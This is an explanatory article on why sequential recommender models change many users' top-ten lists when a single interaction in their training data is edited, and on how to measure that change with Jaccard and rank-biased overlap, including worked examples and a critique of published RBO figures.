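# Keeping recommendations stable when a few users' training data change

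## How a recommender learns from its users, and what counts as a small change

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as songs, products, places or posts, from a large catalogue to show each user. It learns from records of users' past behaviour, and its operator retrains it as new records arrive. One person's behaviour therefore influences the recommendations other people get. The system is stable if its recommendations stay much the same when the records change slightly.

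Suppose Ana taps a song by accident on a music service, which logs it as a play. An engineer later deletes that play and retrains the model from scratch with the same settings and the same random starting point. Another user, Ben, has the same log as before, but the top ten songs on his screen are now different or in a different order. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, ran this kind of experiment on four models and four public datasets. Changing a single interaction (one recorded event in which a user plays, visits, buys or posts to an item at a given time) altered the lists of all users, while the models' measured accuracy barely changed.

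### From a history to a ranked list

The models in these experiments are sequential recommenders, which take the ordered list of items a user has already chosen and predict the next one. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) describes one such model, SASRec. Every item in the catalogue has an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts. The network takes the embeddings of the user's past items, in order, and condenses them into one vector of the same length. To score each item in the catalogue, it multiplies this vector by the item's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. A high score means the model predicts that the item is a likely next choice.

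Sorting the scores from high to low gives the rank list. For a catalogue of 1,000 songs, the list has 1,000 places, of which the user sees perhaps the first ten. When the user plays another song, it is added to the history and the model computes a new list.

Training cases come from cutting up the histories. If Ben played songs A, B, C and D, the model has three predictions to practise on: B from A, then C from A and B, then D from all three. A history of *m* interactions yields *m* − 1 cases. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, a paper on how to stabilise such models, write the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

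$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{u}\;\sum_{t=1}^{m_u-1} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathbf{1}^{S^u_{t+1}},\; \Theta(S^u_1,\dots,S^u_t)\big)$$

Here Θ is the model, $S^u_1,\dots,S^u_t$ are the first *t* items in user *u*'s history, and $\mathbf{1}^{S^u_{t+1}}$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the item that came next. CE is cross-entropy. If the model's scores are converted into probabilities that add up to 1, it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the true next item. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 3.0 when *p* is 0.05.

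The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the item the user chose next. It doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other items. If song D came next and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 whether song E ranks above or below song F, even if both are in the top ten that Ben sees. Oh and colleagues give this gap in the training goal as one reason for the instability.

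### Measuring next-item accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate these models with two metrics, both of which depend only on the true next item's position in the rank list. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by that position. Recall@10 is the share of test cases in which the item is in the top ten.

Suppose the model makes one prediction each for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the songs they play next are ranked 1, 4 and 20. MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3, or 0.433. Recall@10 is 2/3, because Cleo's song is ranked below the top 10. If Ana's song slips from first place to second, MRR falls to 0.267 and Recall@10 does not change. If Cleo's song slips from 20 to 40 instead, MRR falls only to 0.425. Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015), in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the practical reason for using both kinds of measure: recall suits pages where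 the order of recommendations does not matter, and MRR suits pages where users must scroll to reach the lower items.

If the model reshuffles all the other songs in the three lists but leaves the three true ones at positions 1, 4 and 20, neither number changes. In one of the comparisons by Oh and colleagues, an LSTM (a standard network for sequences) had an MRR of 0.8250 before one random interaction was deleted and 0.8241 after, though its lists had changed. Detecting such changes requires a separate measure of how similar two whole lists are.

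Accuracy figures from different papers are often not comparable. In *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019) rank the true item against the entire catalogue. Kang and McAuley rank it against 100 randomly drawn items, which is far easier. Random guessing would get a Recall@10 of about 10% that way, compared with 1% for a full catalogue of 1,000 items. Kang and McAuley also hold back only each user's last interaction for testing, while both stability papers by Oh and colleagues hold back the last tenth of each user's history.

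### The models and the data

Research on stability often uses the same seven models. Four are recurrent networks, which process a user's history one item at a time and update a running summary after each.

- LSTM, short for long short-term memory, has gates that control what the summary keeps and what it drops.
- GRU4Rec, the model of Hidasi and colleagues, uses a related gated unit. They built it for sites that know a visitor's current session and little else.
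- LatentCross, which comes from Google and which YouTube has used, brings in context such as the time between interactions. Its source is *Latent Cross*.
- JODIE, by Kumar and colleagues, couples two recurrent networks, one for users and one for items, so that each interaction updates the embeddings of both.

The remaining three use self-attention, which processes all the past items together and weights each by its relevance to the prediction. SASRec predicts each item only from the items before it. TiSASRec (Li, Wang and McAuley, 2020) also uses the time intervals between items. BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is trained to fill in randomly blanked-out items in a history from the items on both sides. It makes a recommendation by filling in a blank added at the end.

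Some of these models originally used a different loss from the one above. The original SASRec contrasts the true next item with one random item per step, and the original GRU4Rec contrasts it with a sample of other items. JODIE predicts an embedding and minimises its distance from the embedding of the true item. In all of these models, the item the user chose is the only one that training is designed to move up.

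The two papers by Oh and colleagues use four public datasets, excluding users with fewer than ten interactions. The last column shows how many interactions make up 0.1% of each dataset.

| Dataset | One interaction is | Users | Items | Interactions | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | playing a song | 980 | 1,000 | 1,293,103 | 1,293 |
| Foursquare | checking in at a place | 2,106 | 5,597 | 192,602 | 193 |
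| Wikipedia | editing a page | 1,914 | 1,000 | 142,143 | 142 |
| Reddit | posting to a subreddit | 4,675 | 953 | 134,489 | 134 |

These catalogues are small. Hidasi and colleagues say that even a medium-sized web shop has tens of thousands of items. The datasets also differ in how predictable their users are. In the versions of three of them that Kumar and colleagues used, a user's next item was the same as the last one 79% of the time on Wikipedia, 61% on Reddit and 8.6% on LastFM. A rule that always ranked the last page first would therefore do very well on Wikipedia, where JODIE's MRR was 0.746, against 0.195 on LastFM. High accuracy on Wikipedia or Reddit mostly reflects users returning to the same item. On LastFM, Oh and colleagues report a Recall@10 of 0.318 for BERT4Rec, the best of their three models by that measure, so the song the listener played next was missing from the top ten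 in about two cases out of three.

### Three kinds of small change

A perturbation is a small change to the training data. It can delete an event, insert one, or replace the item in one. For example, if Ben's history is A, B, C, D, deleting B gives A, C, D; inserting X after A gives A, X, B, C, D; and replacing B with X gives A, X, C, D.

Each such edit affects more than the one line it changes in the log. Removing B eliminates the case that predicted B from A and changes the history in the two later cases, so that C now follows A alone and D follows A and C. An edit near the start of a long history can alter many of that user's training cases.

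In 2022, Oh and colleagues mostly changed one interaction in the whole dataset. In their 2024 experiments, they usually changed 0.1% of interactions, about 1,300 on LastFM. Even such a small share of interactions can involve many of the users. LastFM has only 980 users, so a random 0.1% averages 1.3 interactions per user and affects a large share of them. On Reddit, the same percentage affects at most 134 of 4,675 users, under 3%. To interpret a claim that a system withstands "0.1% perturbations", readers need to know how many users that involves.

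Other work on training data perturbations makes much larger changes. In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) removed one to ten interactions from every user's history before training SASRec and GRU4Rec. On MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings from 6,040 users, removing ten per user deletes about 60,000 ratings, or 6% of the data. Their findings on which part of a history matters most contradict those of Oh and colleagues, and they point to the difference in set-up as an explanation.

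### Changed training data and changed input

Many papers on "noisy" histories test a different kind of change. They train a model once, then corrupt the history it receives at recommendation time, without retraining it. The stress test in *Not All Is Lost* (2026) replaces 35 to 40% of the positions in a user's history with random content while the model's parameters stay fixed. *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation* (2026) does the same with 10, 30 or 50% of positions, and *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) deletes and inserts items in test histories after training on the original ones.

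These changes are severe, far beyond 0.1%, and a model that copes with them is useful. But with fixed parameters, Ana's corrupted history normally affects only Ana's list. Ben's list stays the same because neither his input nor the model has changed. (JODIE is an exception, since each user's interactions keep updating the item embeddings used in other users' predictions.) A change to the training data can affect Ben's list because it changes the parameters, which all users share. Good results on corrupted input are therefore no evidence that a model's recommendations will stay stable when it is retrained on changed data.

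### Accidents and attacks

The same edit to the log can have an innocent cause or a hostile one. Oh and colleagues give the examples of a shopper who clicks on the wrong product and a bot that generates many interactions in a short time. *Multi-Granularity Sequence Denoising with Weakly Supervised Signal for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) also names accidental clicks and malicious fake interactions as sources of noise. There are other innocent causes besides accidental clicks. *Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) separates these from clickbait, where the user meant to click but the click is weak evidence of what they like. Records can also be missing without anyone having made a mistake. Betello and colleagues describe viewers who watch films on several streaming services, each of which records only some of their viewing.

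An operator worried about accidents needs to know the average effect over many random changes, while one worried about attacks needs to know the effect of the worst change an attacker could both find and carry out. Someone outside the company can add plays through their own accounts but ordinarily can't delete a stranger's. Oh and colleagues report most fully on deletions in both papers, and those results bear more directly on noise and missing records than on attacks, even when an algorithm has picked the most disruptive interaction to delete.

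## Measuring how much the recommendations change

An edit to Ana's log can change Ben's list only by changing the model's parameters. To measure that effect, an engineer has to train the model twice, with and without the edit, and compare the resulting lists.

1. Set aside the last part of each user's history for testing.
2. Train a model, Θ, on the original training data.
3. Perturb the training data and train a second model, Θ′, with the same random seed, starting weights and settings.
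4. Give both models the same test histories and save the two rank lists for every test case.
5. Score how similar the two lists are in each case, and average the scores.
6. Repeat with other perturbations and other seeds.

The seed sets the random numbers that a network's weights start from. Betello and colleagues found that two models with different starting weights produce different lists even when their training data are identical. If the seed changed along with the data, nobody could tell which change had moved Ben's songs. A simple check is to train twice on the unedited data with the same seed, which should produce identical lists. If the lists differ, something else is changing them, often graphics-card arithmetic that runs in a slightly different order each time.

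Oh and colleagues call the average in step 5 RLS:

$$\mathrm{RLS} = \frac{1}{|X_{test}|}\sum_{X_n \in X_{test}} \mathrm{similarity}\big(R_{\Theta}^{X_n},\, R_{\Theta'}^{X_n}\big)$$

Here $X_{test}$ is the set of test cases, and $R_{\Theta}^{X_n}$ is the rank list that model Θ produces for case $X_n$. RLS stood for Rank List Sensitivity in 2022 and Rank List Stability in 2024, but the formula is the same, and a higher value means a more stable model under both names.

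The average is over test cases, not users, so a listener with ten times as many plays as another counts ten times as much. A tenth of LastFM is about 129,000 plays by 980 people. An operator who wants every user to count equally would need to average within each user first.

One original model can be compared with many perturbed ones that share its seed, so repeating the procedure doesn't require training a new original model each time. Three seeds with five perturbations each take 18 training runs, three on the original data and 15 on perturbed data. Training runs by Betello and colleagues took an hour and a half on average on a single graphics card. At that speed, the whole test would take 27 hours.

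### Why the change in MRR is not enough

MRR depends only on the rank of the true next item, so it would stay the same even if the other nine songs in Ben's top ten were all replaced. Comparing the two models' MRR would therefore miss such changes, although it would be simpler and most teams compute MRR anyway.

MRR can also stay the same when the true items change rank, because it is an average. If Ana's next song drops from first place to second and Cleo's rises from second to first, the two changes cancel out.

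MRR can also change a lot when the lists barely change. If Θ′ only swaps the first two songs in Ana's list, and she next plays the one that was on top, her contribution to MRR falls from 1 to 0.5, even though she still sees the same ten songs. Neither a stable MRR nor a change in MRR therefore shows how much the lists have changed. RLS needs a similarity function that also accounts for the other items in the lists, and Oh and colleagues use two such functions.

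### Counting shared items

Top-10 Jaccard takes the ten highest items from each list and divides the number they share by the number of distinct items in both. Two top-ten lists that share *s* items contain 20 − *s* distinct ones, so

$$J = \frac{s}{20-s}, \qquad s = \frac{20J}{1+J}$$

| Shared items out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 Jaccard | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 |

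Two lists that have half their songs in common get a Jaccard score of only 0.33. Oh and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the interactions in LastFM at random and report a top-10 Jaccard of 0.275 for TiSASRec, which rose to 0.659 after they fine-tuned it with FINEST, their stabilising method. These scores correspond to 4.3 and 7.9 shared songs out of ten.

Those conversions are slightly too high, because each published figure is an average over many lists. Suppose half of all users keep their whole top ten and the other half lose all of it. The average Jaccard is 0.5, which converts to 6.7 shared songs, but the true average is 5. The average number of shared songs always lies between 10*J* and 20*J*/(1 + *J*), which is 2.8 to 4.3 for a Jaccard of 0.275 and 6.6 to 7.9 for 0.659. Anyone with access to the lists can avoid the problem by counting shared songs directly.

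Jaccard similarity ignores order, so a reversed top ten still scores 1. It also ignores how far an item falls when it leaves the list, so a song that drops from tenth place to eleventh lowers the score as much as one that drops from first to 900th. *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* treats the stability of the top items and the stability of the ranking as separate properties, each with its own metric. Stable top items are mostly enough for a page that shows ten album covers in a grid, but a service that plays the list from the top also needs a stable ranking.

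### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) designed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists that may be incomplete or share only some members, such as two search engines' results for the same query.

The calculation moves down both lists together. At each depth *d* it counts the items that appear in the first *d* places of both lists, in any order, and divides by *d*. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) calls this fraction the agreement at depth *d*. RBO is a weighted average of the agreements:

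$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B) = (1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d}\cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

$A_{1:d}$ is the set of the first *d* items in list *A*. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. If a reader compares the two lists from the top and, after each depth, continues to the next with probability *p*, RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where the reader stops. At *p* = 0.9, the reader stops at depth 10 on average. As *p* approaches 0, only the first item counts.

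Suppose Θ ranks five songs for Ben in the order A, B, C, D, E, and Θ′ gives B, A, C, F, D. With *p* = 0.9:

| Depth | First model | Second model | Shared | Agreement | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 2 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, C | 3 | 1 | 0.0810 | 0.0810 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, F | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0729 | 0.0547 |
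| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | B, A, C, F, D | 4 | 0.8 | 0.0656 | 0.0525 |

The products add up to 0.278. If Θ′ had given A, B, C, E, F, the two lists would still share four songs and have a top-5 Jaccard of 0.67. But without the swap at the top, they would agree at depth 1, and that alone would raise RBO to 0.378.

### Identical lists that score below 1

A score of 0.278 looks low for two lists with four songs in common. The reason is that the weights add up to 1 only over an endless list. If two lists of length *k* are identical, the agreement is 1 at every depth, and RBO is the sum of the first *k* weights:

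$$(1-p)\left(1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}\right) = 1-p^k$$

Multiplying out the left side cancels every term except 1 and −*p*ᵏ. At *p* = 0.9, identical lists of five items score 0.41, lists of ten score 0.65 and lists of twenty score 0.88. An engineer who computes plain RBO on two identical top-ten lists and gets 0.65 might therefore report that a third of the agreement has gone.

Betello and colleagues fix this with FRBO, short for finite rank-biased overlap. They subtract the lowest score that two lists of length *k* can get and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

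$$\mathrm{FRBO@}k = \frac{\mathrm{RBO@}k - \min}{\max - \min}$$

The maximum is $1-p^k$. The minimum is 0 as long as the catalogue has at least 2*k* items, because the two lists can then have nothing in common. In a smaller catalogue some overlap is unavoidable: two top-ten lists drawn from 15 songs must share at least five. (The paper's printed formula for that case adds up the forced overlap down to the bottom of the catalogue. For shorter lists the sum should stop at depth *k*.) Real catalogues are nearly always large enough to ignore this, which leaves

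$$\mathrm{FRBO@}k = \frac{\mathrm{RBO@}k}{1-p^k}$$

Ben's two lists then score 0.278 / 0.410 = 0.68.

Another common repair, extrapolated RBO, assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth continues forever. It adds $p^k$ times that agreement to the plain score. For Ben's lists, this adds 0.59 × 0.8 and raises the score to 0.75. Identical lists score 1 under this version too.

Neither repair makes a practical difference when the list includes the whole catalogue, and Oh and colleagues define RBO over all items. At *p* = 0.9, the missing weight is below 1% for a list of 44 items and practically zero for a list of 1,000.

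### What unrelated lists would score

A similarity score also needs a baseline, which is the score two random lists would get. Without it, a score of 0.5 for Ben's two lists could mean that they are half alike or that they are unrelated.

For RBO the floor is easy to work out. Take two random orderings of *N* items. Each of the first *d* items in one list has a chance of *d*/*N* of being among the first *d* in the other. The expected number of shared items is therefore *d*²/*N*, and the expected agreement is *d*/*N*. With this in the formula for RBO,

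$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RBO}] = \frac{1-p}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} d\,p^{\,d-1} \approx \frac{1-p}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}$$

The approximation holds when *N* is much larger than 1/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 the result is 10/*N*, or 0.01 for 1,000 songs.

Dragnev (2024) got the same answer by simulation in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*. For random lists from a catalogue of 1,000, cut at 100 places, the average overlap was 0.0100 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.0199 at *p* = 0.95. The formula gives 0.0100 and 0.0200.

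Average overlap, an older measure that gives every depth the same weight, has a very different floor. *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) describes it alongside RBO. Its expected value for two random lists is the average of 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1, which is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), or just over 0.5 whatever the size of the catalogue.

| Expected score of two random lists | 1,000 items (LastFM) | 5,597 items (Foursquare) |
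|---|---|---|
| Top-10 Jaccard | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| RBO, *p* = 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| Equal weight at every depth | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Other ranking metrics also need a random baseline. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) work out the expected value and variance of MAP@k, a common accuracy measure, for random recommendations.

Random order is a lenient baseline for a recommender, though, because any two models trained on the same service will tend to put popular songs near the top, and their lists will overlap for that reason alone. A stricter test is to compare Ben's list with Ana's, both from the same model. If Ben's lists before and after retraining are no more alike than his and Ana's, retraining has preserved the general popularity of songs but not what was specific to Ben. A service that shows everyone the same bestseller chart can have perfect RLS, so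 a stability score means little without an accuracy score.

### Which RBO is in the published figures?

In their 2022 paper, Oh and colleagues say that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5. But their formula gives 0.01 for such lists on LastFM when *p* = 0.9, which their 2024 paper describes as the recommended value. The two figures can't come from the same calculation. Equal weights would produce a floor of 0.5.

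A software default is probably the explanation. A widely used Python package, *Rank-biased Overlap (RBO)*, includes an example that compares the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 without setting *p*. The result is 0.8333, the plain average of the three agreements 1, 1/2 and 1. With *p* = 0.9, the RBO formula gives 0.226. The package therefore defaults to *p* = 1, which it treats as equal weights, although the formula itself doesn't work at that value because 1 − *p* is zero. A reviewer of the 2024 paper wrote that Oh and colleagues use this package. If their code calls the function without setting *p*, the scores it labels RBO are actually average overlap.

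The instructions for the code that Oh and colleagues released with the 2022 paper list the defaults for training epochs, batch size, learning rate and several other settings, but not for *p*.

The published numbers support the same conclusion. For an LSTM on Foursquare, after deletions chosen by CASPER, a method for finding especially disruptive interactions, Oh and colleagues report an RBO of 0.646 and a top-10 Jaccard of 0.114, which corresponds to about two shared places out of ten. If two lists share only two of their first ten places, their RBO at *p* = 0.9 can be at most 0.655. To reach this maximum, both lists must start with the same two places in the same order, followed by eight places that differ completely. Each list must then continue with the eight that the other has just shown, so that the two agree fully from depth 18 down. Allowing for a mixture of better and worse lists,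 an average Jaccard of 0.114 caps the average RBO at about 0.66. Thousands of real lists would have to be almost exactly at this limit to average 0.646. With equal weights, an RBO of 0.646 is unremarkable, since lists that disagree at the top can still agree broadly over 5,597 places.

All this is an inference, but it is the most natural reading of the evidence, and it changes what the RBO figures mean. Someone with the scripts that produced the tables could check it in a minute by scoring two shuffled lists.

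Scores with equal weights would therefore reflect little of what users see. At *p* = 0.9, the first ten ranks determine 86% of the score, according to a formula that Dragnev reproduces, which includes their effect on the agreement at greater depths. With equal weights, the same calculation gives them 5.6% on a catalogue of 1,000 items and 1.3% on Foursquare. The rest of the score depends on places far down the list, which hardly anyone scrolls to.

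The scale would also start at 0.5 instead of near 0. TiSASRec's RBO on LastFM would then be about halfway between shuffled and identical lists before fine-tuning with FINEST (0.753), and about 84% of the way after it (0.921). The floor also changes percentage gains. Oh and colleagues report that FINEST beats the best competing method here by 21%, 0.921 against 0.764, but measured from a floor of 0.5, the lead is 59%. The raw percentages are therefore hard to interpret, because they can understate the method's advantage as well as overstate it.

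The paper reports top-10 Jaccard alongside RBO throughout its main comparison. Top-10 Jaccard does not depend on *p*, so it is the safer of the two measures for the part of the list that users see.

### What a stability report should state

A usable result might read as follows, with invented numbers:

We deleted 0.1% of interactions at random, which affected 700 of 980 users. Over ten pairs of models, top-10 Jaccard averaged 0.27 (standard deviation 0.02), compared with a chance level of 0.005 and a reseeding level of 0.30. FRBO over the top 20, with *p* = 0.9, averaged 0.41, compared with a chance level of 0.007 and a reseeding level of 0.44. Top-10 Jaccard was 0.15 for the fifth of users with the lowest MRR.

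An RBO score depends on which version is used. Ben's two five-song lists score 0.28 on plain RBO, 0.68 on FRBO, 0.71 with equal weights and 0.75 on extrapolated RBO. Defaults also differ between packages. PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a function in a search-research toolkit, sets *p* to 0.99. Anyone reporting RBO should give the version, *p* and the depth, and check the set-up by scoring one pair of identical lists and one pair of shuffled ones.

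The reseeding level is the similarity between the recommendation lists of two models trained on identical data with different seeds. If deleting 0.1% of the data leaves the lists as similar as changing the seed does, the deletion is no more disruptive than the randomness in training. The data change itself matters if the lists are much less similar. A Jaccard similarity of 0.27 is hard to interpret without this comparison.

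The spread has to be measured across repeated training runs, because the 129,000 test cases on LastFM all depend on the same two models. A margin of error that treats the test cases as independent will be far too narrow. Oh and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different seeds and published the averages with significance tests. Three runs are few, since the 95% margin around an average of three is about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, compared with 0.7 for an average of ten.

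An average can also hide differences in stability between users. When Oh and colleagues grouped LastFM's listeners by how accurate BERT4Rec's predictions were for them, the fifth with the lowest MRR received less stable lists than the high-accuracy group. These users already get the least accurate recommendations, and the overall RLS alone would not show that their lists are also less stable.

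## Why a few users' data can change everyone's list

The smallest test of a recommender's stability changes one interaction in the dataset. Oh and Kumar (2022) ran this test on LSTM, TiSASRec, JODIE and LatentCross in *Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems to Untargeted Interaction Perturbations*, an early version of the 2022 study on Rank List Sensitivity. They trained each model for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Then they deleted a random interaction, inserted one, or replaced the item in one, and trained the model again on the same hardware from the same starting weights.

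Across the four datasets, the RBO between the old and new lists was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and sometimes below 0.6. The table gives the scores for Foursquare. "First" and "last" mean that the edit was to a randomly chosen user's first or last interaction, and "any" means that it could be to any interaction in the training data.

| RBO after one edit | Delete first | Delete any | Delete last | Replace first | Replace any | Replace last |
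|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.788 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.781 |
| TiSASRec | 0.878 | 0.912 | 0.852 | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.855 |
| JODIE | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.842 | 0.887 | 0.941 | 0.899 |
| LatentCross | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.961 | 0.842 | 0.949 | 0.985 |

These scores probably come from the version of RBO that weights every depth equally and gives two shuffled lists about 0.5. In the same paper, one especially disruptive insertion left LatentCross's lists with an average top-10 Jaccard of 0.016 but an average RBO of 0.514. If RBO had been computed with *p* = 0.9, lists with so little overlap in their top 10 could have averaged at most about 0.33. In the equal-weight version, LSTM's 0.78 is only a little over halfway from shuffled to identical.

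LatentCross was usually the most stable of the four. After one random insertion, its top-10 Jaccard on Foursquare was 0.72, so on average a user kept between 7.2 and 8.4 of the ten recommended places. That is a noticeable change for one extra check-in among nearly 200,000. Because this is an average, some users' top ten may not have changed at all.

Accuracy hardly changed. In the published version's table, LSTM's MRR fell from 0.825 by less than 0.001. The table doesn't name its dataset, but it is most likely Wikipedia. The early version has a similar table explicitly for Wikipedia, where LSTM's MRR was 0.8202 before the edit and 0.8183 after. LastFM is implausible because Oh and colleagues later reported an MRR of about 0.16 on it for all three of their models.

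Wikipedia's editors usually return to the page they edited last, so a model can put that page far ahead of everything else. MRR will then barely change even if the rest of the list does. A steady MRR on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that accuracy would also hold on a dataset like LastFM.

### How one play reaches another user's screen

Ana and Ben have separate histories, but the same parameters produce both their lists. Each song's embedding has 128 numbers in these experiments, so LastFM's 1,000 songs have 128,000 numbers in their embeddings alone, and every listener's scores depend on them. When Ana accidentally taps song X, training raises X's score for histories like hers by adjusting X's embedding and the network's weights, which are also used to compute Ben's scores.

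If the effect ended there, it would be tiny, because Ana's tap is one case among more than a million. But training is a long chain of small steps, each of which starts where the last one stopped. The program takes a mini-batch, a small group of training cases, adjusts the parameters, and moves on to the next. In its plainest form, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full set of parameters before batch $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

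Suppose Ana's tap is in batch 500. Two training runs, one with the tap and one without, are identical up to that batch and have slightly different parameters after it. Batch 501 is the same in both runs, but the gradient depends on the current parameters, so the two runs now take different steps. The gap between them, $\delta_t$, changes roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

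$H_t$ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how much the gradient changes when the parameters do, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the gap unchanged. If the steps are small, the gap shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards. It stays the same where the loss is flat and grows where the loss curves downwards, and later batches can multiply it again.

A gap between two training runs that grew by 0.1% per step would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. It can't keep growing at that rate forever, because two models that both fit the data can only differ so much. Betello and colleagues used batches of 4,096 cases, or about 240 steps per epoch for a million ratings, and allowed up to 300 epochs. Each epoch also includes the edited batch, which pushes the runs apart again.

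Oh and Kumar attribute the instability to this chain of updates and to the training goal, which only rewards ranking the true next item highly. They don't test the two causes separately, but the two could plausibly work together. Training keeps correcting any difference that makes the true next item less likely, but does much less to correct one that only reorders the other items.

Training partly constrains the order of the other items, because some of them are the true next item in other training cases. Suppose 100 listeners have histories like Ben's, and six of them went on to play song E while five played song F. Those plays are weak evidence for scoring E above F. If one play of E is deleted, the two songs are tied, and small chance differences in training can decide their order.

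### How near ties reorder a list

A rank list shows only the order of the scores, so a tiny change in score can move an item several places. In the invented example below, no score changes by more than 0.01.

| Song | Old score | Shift | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.310 | −0.010 | 2.300 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2.304 | +0.004 | 2.308 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2.297 | +0.009 | 2.306 | 3 | 2 |
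| D | 2.291 | −0.006 | 2.285 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 2.288 | −0.008 | 2.280 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 2.283 | +0.010 | 2.293 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 2.279 | +0.007 | 2.286 | 7 | 5 |

If Ben's screen shows five songs, F and G replace D and E, and a different song appears at the top. The training loss barely changes, however. If no score moves by more than 0.01, each song's probability changes by at most about 2%, and the loss for a case changes by at most 0.02.

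Two adjacent items in a list swap places when the lower item's score gains more on the higher one's than the gap between them. These gaps are smaller in large catalogues. If 1,000 scores were spread evenly over a range of 10, the average gap would be 0.01, and for Foursquare's 5,597 places it would be below 0.002. Real scores are not spread evenly, and the items at the top may be further apart. An engineer can check a real model by comparing the gap between its tenth and eleventh scores with the typical change in a score between two training runs.

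Near ties also help explain why MRR holds steady. If the song Ben plays next has a score of 5 and nothing else is above 2.4, it stays in first place even when the songs below it change order. If it is one of the seven songs in the table, its rank may well change, but these rises and falls mostly cancel out across many listeners.

### Two seeds, identical data

If training itself amplifies small differences, the lists should also change when nobody edits the data. Betello and colleagues trained SASRec and GRU4Rec twice on identical data, changing only the seed. They compared the top 20 items from the two runs with FRBO and recorded how much the runs differed in accuracy, measured by precision, recall, MRR and NDCG. The last two give more credit when the true item ranks higher.

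| Dataset | SASRec: FRBO | SASRec: largest accuracy difference | GRU4Rec: FRBO | GRU4Rec: largest accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.466 | 0.5% | 0.337 | 1.7% |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.549 | 0.5% | 0.311 | 3.5% |
| Foursquare New York | 0.398 | 0.9% | 0.110 | 0.6% |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.418 | 1.4% | 0.210 | 4.7% |

The most striking result is GRU4Rec's for New York, where the two models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.6%, but their lists of 20 places had only between 1.7 and 3.1 in common on average (a Jaccard similarity of 0.083). Even in the most stable case, SASRec on MovieLens 1M, the two lists shared at most 14.5 films out of 20 on average.

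The accuracy differences in Betello and colleagues' table are below 1% in 23 of the 32 comparisons, although the paper describes them as almost always below 1%. The exceptions include GRU4Rec's MRR on Tokyo, which differed by 4.7%, so reseeding sometimes changes accuracy as well. Each entry comes from a single pair of seeds, which is too few to show how much the similarity varies.

Sparse data may partly explain why the Foursquare lists were less stable. The New York data has 38,333 places and only about six check-ins per place, while MovieLens 1M has about 250 ratings per film. Six check-ins are little evidence of where a place belongs in a ranking, so the starting weights can have more influence on its position.

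### Does an edit act like a new seed?

These results suggest a different interpretation of the single-interaction experiment. The content of Ana's tap may hardly matter, and deleting it may change the course of training as a new random seed would. This is still a hypothesis for single deletions.

An edit could have this effect in two ways. One is the amplification described above. The other is that removing a row changes which data the random numbers apply to, even if the seed stays the same. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order, for example to shuffle the data or to switch off random parts of the network during training (a technique called dropout). If one row is missing, every later row moves up one place, so the batches contain different rows and the same random numbers apply to different rows.

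Replacing an item leaves the number of rows unchanged, so it should avoid most of the row and batch shifts that a deletion causes. On Foursquare, LSTM had an RBO of 0.780 after either a random deletion or a random replacement, so it can be this unstable without shifted rows. JODIE scored between 0.82 and 0.84 after deletions but between 0.89 and 0.94 after replacements, so shifted batches may contribute to its instability.

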